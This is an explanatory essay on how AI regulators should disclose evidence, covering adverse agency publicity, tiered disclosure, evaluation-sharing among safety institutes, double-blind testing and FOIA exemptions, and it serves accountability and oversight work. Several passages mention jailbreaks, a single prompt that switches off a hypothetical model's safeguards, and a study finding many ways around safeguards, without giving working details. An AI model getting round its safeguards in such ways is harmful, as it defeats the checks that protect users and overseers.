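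Privacy can be a reason to keep evidence confidential for a long time. A teenager who gives a regulator her conversations with a chatbot may suffer if classmates recognise her, and a worker who complains about a hiring tool may have to apply to the same employers again. Removing names may not be enough, because a few details about age, place and circumstances can identify someone. Even totals can identify people if they cover very small groups.

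### Accusations that turn out to be wrong

An agency's claim can damage a company's reputation whether or not the agency releases its evidence. Gellhorn, a law professor, wrote the classic analysis of this problem in US law. He distinguished publicity that informs or warns the public from publicity that an agency uses to punish a company or frighten it into settling. A single press release can do both. An agency normally has to give a company notice and a chance of a hearing before issuing a formal order against it, but Gellhorn found that little except officials' common sense restrained their use of publicity.

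In November 1959, shortly before Thanksgiving, the US health secretary, Arthur Flemming, urged people not to buy cranberries from Washington and Oregon because a weedkiller that caused cancer in laboratory rats might have contaminated them. He would not say that cranberries from other states were safe. Almost the whole national crop went unsold, although the government later cleared 99% of it and paid the growers about $9 million. In 1971 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that a brand of green beans might cause botulism. It withdrew the warning three days later, after learning that a patient's antibiotics had produced the only positive test. The manufacturer estimated that it lost millions of dollars.

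Waiting for certainty can be dangerous too. In 1971 a man died of botulism after eating Bon Vivant soup. The FDA recalled one batch, then all of Bon Vivant's products, because the company's records couldn't reliably show which cans were safe. Bon Vivant filed for bankruptcy within a month, and only five cans proved to be contaminated. Gellhorn still thought such an immediate danger called for a fast, widespread warning.

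He proposed that an agency with legal authority to issue a warning should first weigh how much the public needs the warning, whether a less harmful measure would work, how accurate and effective the publicity is likely to be, and how much undeserved harm it might do. He also wanted Congress to let courts review adverse publicity and to compensate its victims.

Gellhorn had prepared his study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. The Conference's *Adverse Agency Publicity* (1973) recommended that agencies publicise pending cases against named parties only in limited circumstances. Agencies should also state prominently when a charge has a limited basis, give advance notice where practicable, and retract erroneous information in the same way they released it. In 1970 the FTC had held a news conference to promote its charges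 that DuPont advertised its antifreeze Zerex deceptively, but it held none when it withdrew the most serious charges a year later.

Nearly four decades later, Cortez (2011) found in *Adverse Publicity by Administrative Agencies in the Internet Era* that most agencies, with the notable exceptions of the FDA and FTC, had still not adopted standards. Cortez also reviewed more than two dozen lawsuits and found judges very reluctant to intervene, mostly because they did not regard a press release as the kind of final action that courts review. Stagnant budgets had made publicity more tempting as a substitute for formal enforcement. Social media gave agencies more outlets for short messages that readers could easily misunderstand, and investors reacted faster.

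Cortez wanted courts to review publicity for abuse of discretion when an agency uses it as a sanction. *The Effect of FDA Advisories on Branded Pharmaceutical Firms' Valuations* found that the share prices of companies targeted by the advisories fell by an average of 3% in three days and 11% in five. Investors may have learned something true about the drugs, so those falls don't show that the warnings were wrong.

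The risk to reputation is a reason to delay an uncertain claim or explain how uncertain it is, but a poor reason to publish the claim without the evidence, because the company then suffers the damage without being able to answer the charge. Secrecy can also make a claim look stronger than it is. The committee behind the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking met for two years in an underground room that members needed special keys to reach. Officials then released the report so dramatically that, according to Gellhorn, many people thought it contained important new evidence. The committee had only reviewed earlier studies, as the report acknowledged. Its warning about smoking was right, but Gellhorn objected to the way officials had oversold it.

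### When a duty to publish suppresses findings

A duty to publish does the most damage when it requires officials to disregard evidence they can't release. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considered such a rule during President Trump's first term.

In 2018 the EPA proposed to ensure that outsiders could reanalyse the dose-response data behind its important decisions. These data show how a pollutant's effects change with exposure. A revised proposal in 2020 offered two options. Under the stricter one, the agency would have used a pivotal study only if independent experts could reanalyse its data, publicly or through restricted access. Under the other, it would have given more weight to studies that met this condition. The final rule, EPA's *Strengthening Transparency in Pivotal Science Underlying Significant Regulatory Actions* (2021), adopted the milder option and covered only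 dose-response data.

Critics of the proposals pointed to studies that link people's exposure to pollution with their medical records. Researchers who promised their subjects confidentiality can't publish those records, so a weaker study with open data might count for more than a stronger one with private data. Some commenters called the proposals a deliberate attempt to suppress studies of human health. The environmental group NRDC, in *Court Strikes Down Trump EPA's Attack on Science and Health* (2021), called the rule a gift to heavily polluting industries.

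The EPA answered that the final rule did not automatically exclude any study and that its administrator could grant exemptions. Open data would let independent experts find errors and test other assumptions. "Transparency is superior to trust," the agency wrote, quoting a group of scientists. Its administrator, Andrew Wheeler, defended the rule in the *Wall Street Journal* as a way to give the public more access to the data, according to Eilperin and Dennis (2021).

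As the EPA said, the final rule was much narrower than the earlier versions. According to an EPA fact sheet, it did not require the agency to collect or publish any dose-response data. The agency had to identify the studies it relied on, but the rule mainly changed how much weight it gave them. Unlike publication by default, the rule could therefore have changed the agency's conclusions about a harm. Under a similar rule, an AI regulator might give less weight to children's conversations with a chatbot than to figures the chatbot's developer had chosen to release.

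The rule lasted less than four weeks. The EPA issued it on 6 January 2021, two weeks before President Biden took office, under a "housekeeping" power that lets agencies manage their internal affairs. Three environmental groups sued. The U.S. District Court for the District of Montana (2021) concluded that the rule was substantive rather than a matter of internal procedure, and the EPA's new leadership asked the judge to strike it down. Nobody opposed the request, and the judge granted it on 1 February (Campbell and Hutton, 2021, *Court Grants EPA's Motion to Vacate and Remand Final Rule*). The case ended without a ruling on whether an agency should give a study less weight because its data are private.

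## The case for disclosing in tiers

Under tiered disclosure, different readers get different parts of an agency's evidence at different times. Everyone might get the result and the method as soon as the agency makes its claim. The developer might get a working jailbreak the same day so it can block the attack, and approved researchers might get the test questions. Supporters of publication accept some exceptions and supporters of confidentiality accept some private checks, so either view can lead to the same decision about a particular document as tiering would. But supporters of tiers want the agency to sort its evidence item by item, instead of starting from a rule and arguing about exceptions.

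### What government evaluators recommend

One official version of this view appears on the website of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, part of Canada's industry department, ISED. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* belongs to a series by a network of government institutes that test AI. It advises evaluators to be as open as possible by default and lists what they should share:

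- The intent of the test, including whom it represents. A test of ordinary users tells readers little about someone who rewords a forbidden question hundreds of times.
- The method, including how evaluators calculated the score, what instructions they gave to human or AI graders, and how often people checked an AI grader's marks.
- The exact version of the model and its settings.
- The limits of the result. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% range for its score on similar questions runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better.
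- Any conflict of interest, such as a relationship with the developer.

Evaluators should hold back test sets that contain dangerous content, such as instructions for making weapons. ISED suggests that they instead describe how they built and checked the set, perhaps with invented examples. Evaluators should also withhold details of jailbreaks from the public, and keep back part of any test set that could end up in training data. That part has to be large, because developers can use the published questions to generate similar ones and train on those.

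Under the guidance, the public gets enough information to understand the result, trusted bodies such as other governments get more sensitive material, and developers get the details they need to fix their models.

Evaluators still have to make difficult choices, because ISED wants them to disclose their grading instructions but withhold anything about their metrics that could help an attacker. For example, instructions for recognising a useful answer about a nerve agent would probably describe what such an answer contains. The guidance sets no time limit on withholding and names nobody to review the evaluator's decision.

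### What institutes could tell each other

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) considers what the British and American institutes should tell their foreign counterparts. It recommends sharing useful information if the information could not contain a company's secrets and a leak could not help someone build more capable AI or endanger national security. If the information fails either test, the institute should keep it out of the network for now, though it might tell a trusted ally. If the result is unclear, the institute should decide case by case.

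| Category | What it contains | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Lessons about running an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident | Share by default |
| "Gray Area" | Early research, risk estimates and forecasts, detailed test methods, results for models already on the market | Decide case by case |
| "High Trust" | Results for unreleased models, access to those models, developers' secrets, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies | Do not share with the whole network by default |

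A test result can move from "High Trust" to "Gray Area" when the developer releases the model. But the first category includes no findings about particular models, so an institute could share everything in it without enabling its partners to check any claim.

Thurnherr acknowledges that the categories are broad and that the advice depends on present conditions. If the institutes gained the power to compel companies to hand over information, they would have less reason to protect companies' goodwill. Thurnherr also warns that sharing too much could lead every institute to use the same methods, even though some results need several independent checks.

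### Tools that divide the evidence

An agency can publish a summary and the full method but withhold the prompts and answers, which keeps dangerous details secret and the test usable. In *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues advise policymakers to ask what someone is claiming, what they tested and whether the two match. A summary and a method are usually enough to answer those questions, especially if the agency follows a checklist such as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which also covers how well humans perform. But readers can't detect marking mistakes, such as those experts found in the Larch test, without seeing the prompts and answers.

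Redaction removes passages and leaves the rest of a document readable. It suits trade secrets and complainants' names, but readers can sometimes work out what was removed. Suppose the agency reported that Larch helped with 124 of 200 jailbroken requests, including 70 of the 80 for deceptive emails, and blacked out the figure for intrusion tools. Readers could subtract to find that Larch helped with 54 of the 120 requests for intrusion tools.

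Redactions may also hide a weakness in the argument, so it helps if someone who has read the full text says whether the missing material matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) addresses whether redactions by four AI companies removed anything important to its conclusions.

An agency can publish some of its test questions and hold back the rest. It might publish 60 of its 200 malicious requests to Larch. If the next version refused 58 of those 60 (97%) but only 91 of the other 140 (65%), the agency would suspect that the developer had trained the chatbot on the published requests. But a developer that runs the model on its own servers normally receives the questions during the test, so testing can reveal the unpublished ones to it.

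Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that testing has to protect the secrets of both the developer and the evaluators. In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced such a trial in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Google could not see the evaluators' prompts, and the evaluators could not see the weights of Google's model. The prompts were run on the model inside a sealed computing environment on Google's cloud.

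OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Singapore's AI Safety Institute supplied its own unreleased prompts, while a second evaluator, AVERI, used prompts from MLCommons. UK AISI and Anthropic had tried PySyft in 2024, but only on public material. Double-blind evaluation keeps each side's secrets from the other, but the public still has to trust the evaluator to ask fair questions.

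A regulator can delay disclosure for a limited time, such as until a software maker fixes a flaw or a case ends. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for software flaws, normally gives makers 90 days before it publishes the details. The deadline gives the maker a reason to hurry, whereas an agency that promises to publish "when it is safe" adds no such pressure and may never publish. A deadline works badly when nobody can fix the problem, as with a jailbreak for an open-weight model.

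### Letting a few people read everything

An agency can let approved researchers study its evidence under secure conditions. Statistical agencies have long let outsiders analyse confidential records this way, and they check the results before releasing them. This protects private conversations and dangerous test materials while letting someone outside the agency repeat its analysis. But it also lets the agency choose who examines its evidence, and perhaps delay or block what they write.

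Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the related problem of how to get useful results from outside evaluators at AI companies. Evaluators with access may still learn little. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* reports that they often get limited use of a model, limited information and little time. Even if they learn a great deal, the public gains no evidence until they publish what they looked at, what they found and what they were not allowed to see.

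Evaluators may also soften their conclusions to keep their access. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) imagines an evaluator who fears that the company will neither hire him nor invite him back unless his report is glowing. Bak-Coleman argues that conflict-of-interest rules published by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, cannot remove that pressure. An agency that approves researchers one project at a time could have the same influence over them.

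An independent panel could read the whole file and report whether the evidence supports the claim and whether the agency had good reason to withhold the rest. Few people have both the technical skill and the security clearance that panel members would need. Illinois has chosen a similar arrangement for companies. From 2028, a state law will require companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

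A panel that reports only its majority view may make a doubtful claim look settled. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, calls for evaluators inside AI companies to have full editorial control and to disclose their methods, findings and terms of access. It also calls for companies to encourage evaluators to report where they disagree. A panel that checks a government agency could follow the same rules.

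Confidential briefings let legislators hear about intelligence that an agency won't show to researchers, but legislators may be unable to judge it. In 2003, after a secret briefing on the National Security Agency's surveillance, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not fully evaluate it. He was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and secrecy rules kept him from consulting his staff. A legislator who hears that a foreign model threatens national security would need a technical adviser with a security clearance at the briefing.

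### Results before and after safeguards

Four researchers at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, propose dividing test results between governments and the public. Their paper, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), calls for companies to test each model without its safeguards and again with them. The first test estimates what the model could do for someone who stole it or got past its safeguards. The second measures how well the safeguards work.

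Neither result is enough on its own to judge a model's risk. A model that has dangerous knowledge but reliably refuses to share it may be safe on the developer's servers, but not as an open-weight release. If a model answers dangerous questions but knows little, it may do no harm today, though the developer will need to improve its safeguards before releasing a more capable successor.

When publishing everything would be too risky, companies would send their full methods and results to a government institute, which would write a public summary. The public would at least learn whether a model had crossed set thresholds, even if it didn't learn the exact scores.

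Bowen and colleagues tried the approach on four models. They could not obtain versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that the models rarely refused. They also asked 39 open-ended questions that a safety filter had classed as unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o got 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions right, compared with 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o complied with half of the unsafe requests. The other three each complied with 10–15%, or only four to six questions.

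Developers have since replaced these models, but the results show how much information a pass/fail threshold can leave out. With a limit of 60% on the chemistry test, both OpenAI models would fail. With a limit of 80%, all four models would pass, and a public notice of that result would not reveal that GPT-4o complied with half of the unsafe requests. A government institute that used thresholds would therefore need to publish the limit and the reason for choosing it, and report separately on the safeguards.

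### One report, line by line

Suppose the agency that tested Larch now tests whether the developer's next model, Larch 2, can break into a simulated company network. The developer runs Larch 2 on its own servers.

| Line in the report | Decision | Reason and terms |
|---|---|---|
| Larch 2 can take over a lightly defended network without human help | Publish | This is the claim that the public has to judge |
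| It succeeded in 14 of 40 attempts without safeguards and in 2 of 40 with them | Publish | The 95% ranges are 22–50% and 1–17%, and neither figure explains how to attack anything |
| Each attempt lasted up to ten hours, and nobody defended the network | Publish | Readers need to know that a company with active defenders might fare better |
| A human expert took over the same network in nine hours | Publish | The comparison shows how difficult the task was |
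| Two testers think a setup error caused 3 of the 14 successes | Publish | Without those three, the success rate would fall from 35% to 28% |
| Larch 2 found an unknown flaw in a file-sharing program | Delay | The program's maker gets the details now, and the public gets them after a fix or 90 days |
| One prompt switches off the safeguards | Delay | The developer gets the prompt now, and the public gets a description once the developer has blocked it |
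| The network contains these machines and weaknesses | Restrict | Approved researchers can see the design until the agency retires the test, and everyone can see a sample network |
| Full records of the 14 successful attacks | Restrict | Approved researchers and the panel can check them, but an attacker could reuse the steps |
| The developer's monitoring system works in this way | Restrict | The developer supplied the description in confidence, and the panel checks whether it affects the result |

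A journalist could use the public lines to report that Larch 2 is a capable attacker whose safeguards stop most attempts. An expert could question the lack of defenders or the setup error. Nobody outside the restricted group could verify that the 14 successes were real.

The testers' doubt would be the easiest line to misclassify. An agency that wanted a dramatic result could call the doubt internal advice and keep it confidential. To prevent this, the agency could adopt a rule that it must publish anything that changes the size or certainty of a public claim, even if the supporting records stay restricted. If Larch 2 had open weights, the agency would also have to restrict the jailbreak instead of delaying its disclosure.

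### Objections from both sides

Supporters of publication object that tiers let an agency choose the evidence that supports its claims. An agency that wants to condemn a foreign model could publish the worst scores and restrict the answers that might make its scoring look harsh. Each decision might seem reasonable, and outsiders would not see the pattern. The agency could reduce this risk by deciding what to publish before it sees the results, listing every withheld item with a reason and a review date, and letting the panel overrule it. But it would still choose which models to test and which questions to ask.

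Supporters of confidentiality object that even summaries reveal sensitive information. Thurnherr warns that leaked evaluation results could direct rivals or malicious actors towards lines of research they had not considered promising. The public figures for Larch 2 suggest that a copy without safeguards would be well worth stealing. If the agency announced that it was withholding a flaw in a file-sharing program, attackers would know where to look. It could instead leave out the type of program.

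Restricted evidence can leak too. If each reader had a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5% with five readers and 40% with fifty. An agency can reduce these risks by approving fewer readers and writing vaguer summaries, but both steps make its claims harder to check.

### Where the three views part

The three views differ on whether outsiders can check a claim without the hazardous details. If they can't, tiers are much less useful. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz discusses reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their research models had compromised other organisations' systems, and concludes that nobody outside the companies could reproduce or verify what had happened. But those were incidents, and a planned test is easier to document. Researchers could study whether outsiders need the hazardous details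 by planting errors in several evaluation reports, giving some experts the public version and others the full file, and counting the errors each group found.

A second dispute is whether companies withdraw cooperation after a critical publication. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* reports that CAISI has signed more testing agreements, but the number of agreements is weak evidence of how much access they provide. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes them but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, the company's head, pledged in September. Better evidence would compare the same developer's behaviour before and after an institute publicly criticised it, including how early it provided its models, whether it switched off safeguards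 and how many questions it answered.

The views also differ on how often publication spoils cases. Researchers could compare investigations where agencies released evidence early with similar ones where they waited, and count how many witnesses withdrew, records disappeared and cases failed. They would have to allow for the possibility that agencies publish early when their evidence is strong.

Finally, someone has to check the decision to withhold. Supporters of publication want outsiders to be able to challenge it, supporters of confidentiality are more willing to rely on private checks, and a tiered system may depend on a panel that the agency appoints. The choice is partly about whom the public should have to trust, but evidence can help. Independent readers could examine old files and count how many withheld passages were dangerous and how many were merely embarrassing. The share of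 decisions that existing reviewers overturn would be harder to interpret, because a low share could mean either that the agency withheld only what it should or that the reviewers hoped to be reappointed.

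## What US freedom of information law can make an agency release

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets almost anyone, including a journalist or a rival company, request records from a federal agency and sue if the agency refuses, so a judge can sometimes review a decision to withhold evidence. The agency may refuse only under one of nine exemptions. The act covers existing records, so it does not oblige an agency to answer questions or run a new calculation. It does not cover state regulators, which have their own laws.

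### From request to judgment

Suppose a journalist wants the file on Larch, the hypothetical chatbot that an agency accused of helping attackers. She writes to the agency describing the records, and the agency has 20 working days to tell her whether it will release them, or 30 in unusual circumstances. If it refuses, she can appeal to a more senior official and then sue. If it misses the deadline, she can sue at once.

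A requester may find that the agency doesn't have the evidence she wants. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), doctors sought the raw data from a study that linked a diabetes drug to deaths from heart disease. The FDA had relied on the study when it proposed a warning label. The Supreme Court ruled that FOIA did not cover the data, because the government had paid for the study but had never taken possession of the data. Congress later opened some federally funded research data held by universities and other nonprofits. But if an agency tested an AI model on the developer's servers and took away only the scores, the model's answers could still be outside FOIA.

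FOIA also applies to some White House offices but not to the president's closest advisers. This boundary could become important for AI testing because staff at CAISI now report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). FOIA still covers records that remain in the center's own files.

After receiving a request, the agency must make a reasonable search, though it need not find every relevant record. It then decides which exemptions apply. Since 2016, it has been able to withhold an exempt record only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids release. Even then, it must release any part of the record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. For example, a working jailbreak on page 12 of the Larch report would not justify withholding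 the scores on page 3.

Requesters can't easily challenge the withholding of records they haven't seen, so in *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973) the federal appeals court in Washington required the government to describe each withheld record and give its legal ground for withholding it. The resulting list is now called a Vaughn index. An entry might describe a six-page memo, withheld under Exemption 5, from the Larch testers to a deputy director about whether to name the developer. Agencies usually produce the index only after a requester sues.

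According to the Department of Justice's *Litigation Considerations Part 2*, a guide for government lawyers, the judge considers the matter afresh instead of deferring to the agency in the usual way, and the agency has to justify its secrecy. But most cases are decided without a trial, based on sworn declarations by officials. Judges presume that these are honest, so a requester who merely suspects that the agency is hiding something will lose. Judges also often accept officials' predictions of harm to national security.

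If the index is too vague, the judge can demand a better one or read the records in private. The Department of Justice's *Citizens Resp. Ethics Wash. v. DOJ* (2024) summarises a case in which the government had not explained whether anyone had adopted some drafts or what part the drafts had played in a decision. The judge therefore would not accept that they were privileged. But after reading some disputed emails about a disability-rights investigation, the judge agreed that the government could withhold them. This private reading resembles the confidential checks that supporters of secrecy recommend, except that the agency does not choose the reader.

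### Which exemptions could cover an AI test?

Six grounds for withholding matter most for claims about AI harms. They protect different parts of a file.

| Exemption | What it protects | What it might cover in the Larch file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information that officials have properly classified to protect national security | Full records of successful attacks, if an official has classified them |
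| 3 | Information that another statute tells agencies to withhold | Documents that the FTC compelled the developer to produce |
| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential business information from outside the government | The developer's description of its safeguards |
| 5 | Internal advice and drafts, legal advice and some communications with the president | A memo recommending a harsher headline |
| 7(A) | Law enforcement records whose release could interfere with a case | Users' statements, until the case ends |
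| 7(E) | Law enforcement techniques whose release could help people evade the law | Prompts that investigators use to catch chatbots breaking the law |

Exemption 4 became easier to use in 2019. The *Argus Leader*, a newspaper in South Dakota, had asked the Agriculture Department how much money individual shops received through food stamps. For decades, many courts had let agencies withhold commercial information under the exemption only with proof that releasing it would cause substantial competitive harm. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, the Supreme Court dropped that requirement. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The court did not decide whether the assurance is essential.

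AI developers keep most technical details of their models private, and CAISI tests those models under agreements with them, so much of what they give CAISI would qualify as confidential. Under the 2016 harm test, some lower courts have required agencies to show that release would harm the company's commercial interests, which may restore part of the old burden.

Exemption 4 covers only information that the government obtained from someone else. In 2010 the federal appeals court in New York refused to apply it to the Federal Reserve's records of its own emergency loans to banks, because the Federal Reserve had generated the information itself. By the same reasoning, the exemption might protect a developer's account of how Larch works but not Larch's score on a government test. The developer could reply that the score reveals something about a model that the developer supplied in confidence.

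Exemption 5 includes the deliberative process privilege, which protects advice and drafts written before a decision but does not usually protect facts. An agency could withhold a tester's opinion that a result is too weak to announce, but normally not the number of requests Larch answered. It can withhold facts if releasing its selection of them would reveal its internal discussion.

The 2016 test has had its greatest effect on this privilege. In 2021 the appeals court in Washington required an agency to give a "focused and concrete demonstration" that releasing the particular kind of material would impede its future discussions. General statements that officials need to speak freely were not enough. The privilege also expires when a record is 25 years old, but that is too late to help most people concerned about Larch.

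The Freedom of Information Act has no exemption designed for a test that stops working once it is public. Agencies once used Exemption 2, which concerns personnel rules and practices, to withhold material that could help people get around the law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011). An enforcement agency such as the FTC could still try Exemption 7(E), which covers law enforcement techniques, but CAISI doesn't enforce the law. To withhold the questions from the software test on which GLM-5.2 did badly, CAISI might have to classify them, show that they belonged to a contractor, or persuade a judge to extend another exemption to cover them.

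### Does public reliance open an analysis?

An agency can lose the protection of Exemption 5 by adopting an internal analysis as its own. The rule comes from *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975). Sears, a retailer, wanted memos in which lawyers at the National Labor Relations Board had decided whether to bring cases against employers and unions. The Supreme Court ordered the board to release memos that ended a case, because they explained a final decision. It let the board withhold memos that started a case, because they were part of preparing a case the board had yet to decide.

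The court added that an agency cannot use Exemption 5 to withhold an internal memo that it chooses "expressly to adopt or incorporate by reference" in a final decision. An official who banned Larch "for the reasons given in the testers' report" would probably have adopted the report. But in a companion case, the court held that an official who accepts a recommendation does not necessarily accept the reasoning behind it.

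Officials can also adopt a memo through public statements. *National Council of La Raza v. Department of Justice* (2005) concerned a legal memo about whether state and local police could enforce civil immigration law. The attorney general and other officials had repeatedly cited the memo to assure the public and the police that a new policy was lawful. The appeals court in New York ordered the department to release the memo, ruling that officials could not use its reasoning to defend the policy in public and then withhold it as private advice.

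An official does not adopt an analysis just by mentioning it. Suppose an American official wrote that she had banned a chatbot after considering a threat analysis, as Australia's Stephanie Foster did with DeepSeek. A requester would struggle to show that she had adopted the analysis, because she would have said what she read but not why it persuaded her. In 2014 the appeals court in Washington let the Justice Department withhold a legal opinion about the FBI's access to telephone records. Other parts of the government had discussed the opinion publicly, but the court found that the FBI had not adopted its reasoning.

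The rule therefore gives officials a reason to announce a decision without citing the analysis behind it, because they may have to release any analysis they use to explain the decision. They can also avoid releasing it by writing a separate public explanation, which may be smoother than the analysis itself.

Adoption removes only the protection of Exemption 5. Intelligence can stay classified and a developer's secrets can stay confidential even if an official cites them in a speech. A requester can sometimes defeat those exemptions by showing that the government has already officially disclosed the same information. The Department of Justice's *Savage v. DOJ* (2024) reports that the judge rejected a similar argument because the requesters had not identified an official disclosure by the department. A leak to a newspaper would not normally count as an official disclosure.

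Agencies sometimes lose the right to withhold information because officials have already disclosed too much of it. In 2014 the federal appeals court in New York ordered the release of parts of a secret memo on the drone killing of an American citizen. The government had already released a paper containing much of the same legal analysis, and senior officials had described it in speeches.

### Findings that never become final

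The Supreme Court strengthened the protection for unfinished work in *Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021). The EPA had proposed a rule on cooling-water intakes, which can kill fish, at power stations and factories. Staff at two wildlife agencies drafted opinions concluding that the rule would endanger protected species. Their superiors did not approve the drafts, and the EPA changed its proposal. The agencies then concluded that the new version would not endanger any species.

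The Sierra Club, an environmental group, argued that the drafts were in effect the agencies' final view of the original proposal. The court ruled seven to two that the agencies could keep the drafts secret, except for any sections that a lower court might find separable. It asked whether the agency treated the document as its settled position, so a draft does not become a final decision just because nobody writes another version. The court also warned that officials could not hide a decision by stamping it "draft".

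A record's date alone does not always determine whether it is part of an unfinished decision. The Department of Justice's *Campaign Legal Ctr. v. DOJ* (2025) describes emails that officials sent two days after the department's final letter to the Census Bureau. The judge still treated the decision as unfinished when they were sent.

Together, these rulings make a suppressed finding harder to obtain than an announced one. If CAISI publicly named a report as its basis for calling a model dangerous, a requester could argue that the agency had adopted the report. If officials disliked the report and never approved it, they could argue that it was a draft. That argument might apply to the NIST study that found 139 ways around AI systems' safeguards. But NIST would have more trouble withholding the number of successful attacks than the researchers' recommendations, because the number is a fact.

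### The Juul reviews

The closest precedent for a dispute over an AI agency's scientific analysis may be a case about e-cigarettes. In June 2022 the FDA refused to let Juul sell its products in the United States, citing gaps and conflicts in the company's evidence on toxicity. Juul challenged the order in an appeals court and requested the agency's documents on the same day.

FDA scientists wrote two important reviews of Juul's applications, one on toxicology and one on other aspects. According to Tobacco Law Blog's *Hidden FDA Report Raises Questions About Its Approach to Public Records* (2023), the acting head of the FDA's tobacco center said her office had found the toxicology problems decisive, so it did not need to resolve the issues in the second review. The FDA gave Juul the first review but withheld the second under the deliberative process privilege. Juul sued in September 2022 (Troutman,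 2023).

In April 2024 a federal judge in Washington gave Juul and the FDA each part of what they wanted in Juul's freedom of information suit against the agency (Mealey's, *Juul Gets Partial Win In FOIA Suit Against FDA*, 2024). The FDA did much better overall, because the privilege covered most of the files (Curley, *FDA Can Keep Most Docs Hidden From Juul's FOIA Request*, 2024). The ruling did not lead to an appeal that might have set a wider precedent. The FDA withdrew its ban that June, and Juul agreed to drop the suit (Capriel, *Juul Ends FOIA Suit Over FDA E-Cig Decisions*, 2024).

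An AI regulator could divide its evidence the same way. It might ban a companion chatbot for encouraging self-harm, publish its analysis of the conversations where that happened, and withhold a separate review of whether the chatbot helped lonely users. Readers could check the stated reason for the ban but not whether the agency had ignored evidence against the ban. The comparison is imperfect because Juul needed the FDA's permission to sell its products, and most AI developers don't need permission to sell theirs. A trial judge's ruling also doesn't bind other judges.

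### Protect Democracy's suit

Protect Democracy is using FOIA to seek the White House's unpublished testing framework, which a June 2026 executive order called for. On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the framework was finished but declined to describe its contents. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) quotes the official as saying, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them".

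Four days later the group sent requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the Treasury and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) asked for six kinds of record. Three concerned the framework's text, the companies involved and its legal basis. The other three concerned the terms, participants and legal basis of GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse through which companies coordinate on software weaknesses.

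The group asked for faster processing, which FOIA allows when an organisation that informs the public shows an urgent need. An agency has ten days to decide whether to grant this. On 17 August ONCD replied that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources to find and review the records. The Treasury and the Commerce bureau did not answer in time, and OSTP asked the group to send its request by another route.

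Protect Democracy sued in the federal trial court in Washington on 1 September, before the ordinary deadline of 20 working days. It argued that the agencies should have expedited its request, because each new model might go through a review whose rules the public could not see. It asked the judge to order the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and to release the records with a Vaughn index by the end of the month.

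OSTP soon produced 132 pages, which Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the AI industry, described in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). OSTP had blacked out nearly everything of interest, but the pages showed that OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

Outside the court, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right urged the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). In their letter, published by ARI (2026), they argued that Congress needed to read the framework while writing its own AI rules. Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that it was still secret in October, when Democrats in Congress pressed the White House again.

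In September the two sides reached an agreement over the documents, but the government then refused to produce the important ones, as The Information reported. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), on the website Bot Mutiny, describes the government's letter and index in detail. By then Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to four categories. On 30 October ONCD, replying for all four agencies, listed 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page, claiming that no part could reasonably be separated and released.

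| Withheld records | Length | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 1 record, 7 pages | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 1 record, 7 pages | 5 |
| Emails and a letter telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release | 28 records, 46 pages | 1, 3 and 4 |

The government invoked Exemption 1, writing that release could cause "grave damage to national security". Protect Democracy had said in its complaint that it wanted only unclassified material, and it can point to the official's remark in August. That remark may not decide the case, because President Obama's 2009 order on classification allows officials to classify a record after someone has requested it, if they consider each document individually and a senior official is involved. The judge would also want to know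 how the framework became secret if officials had already shown it to AI companies.

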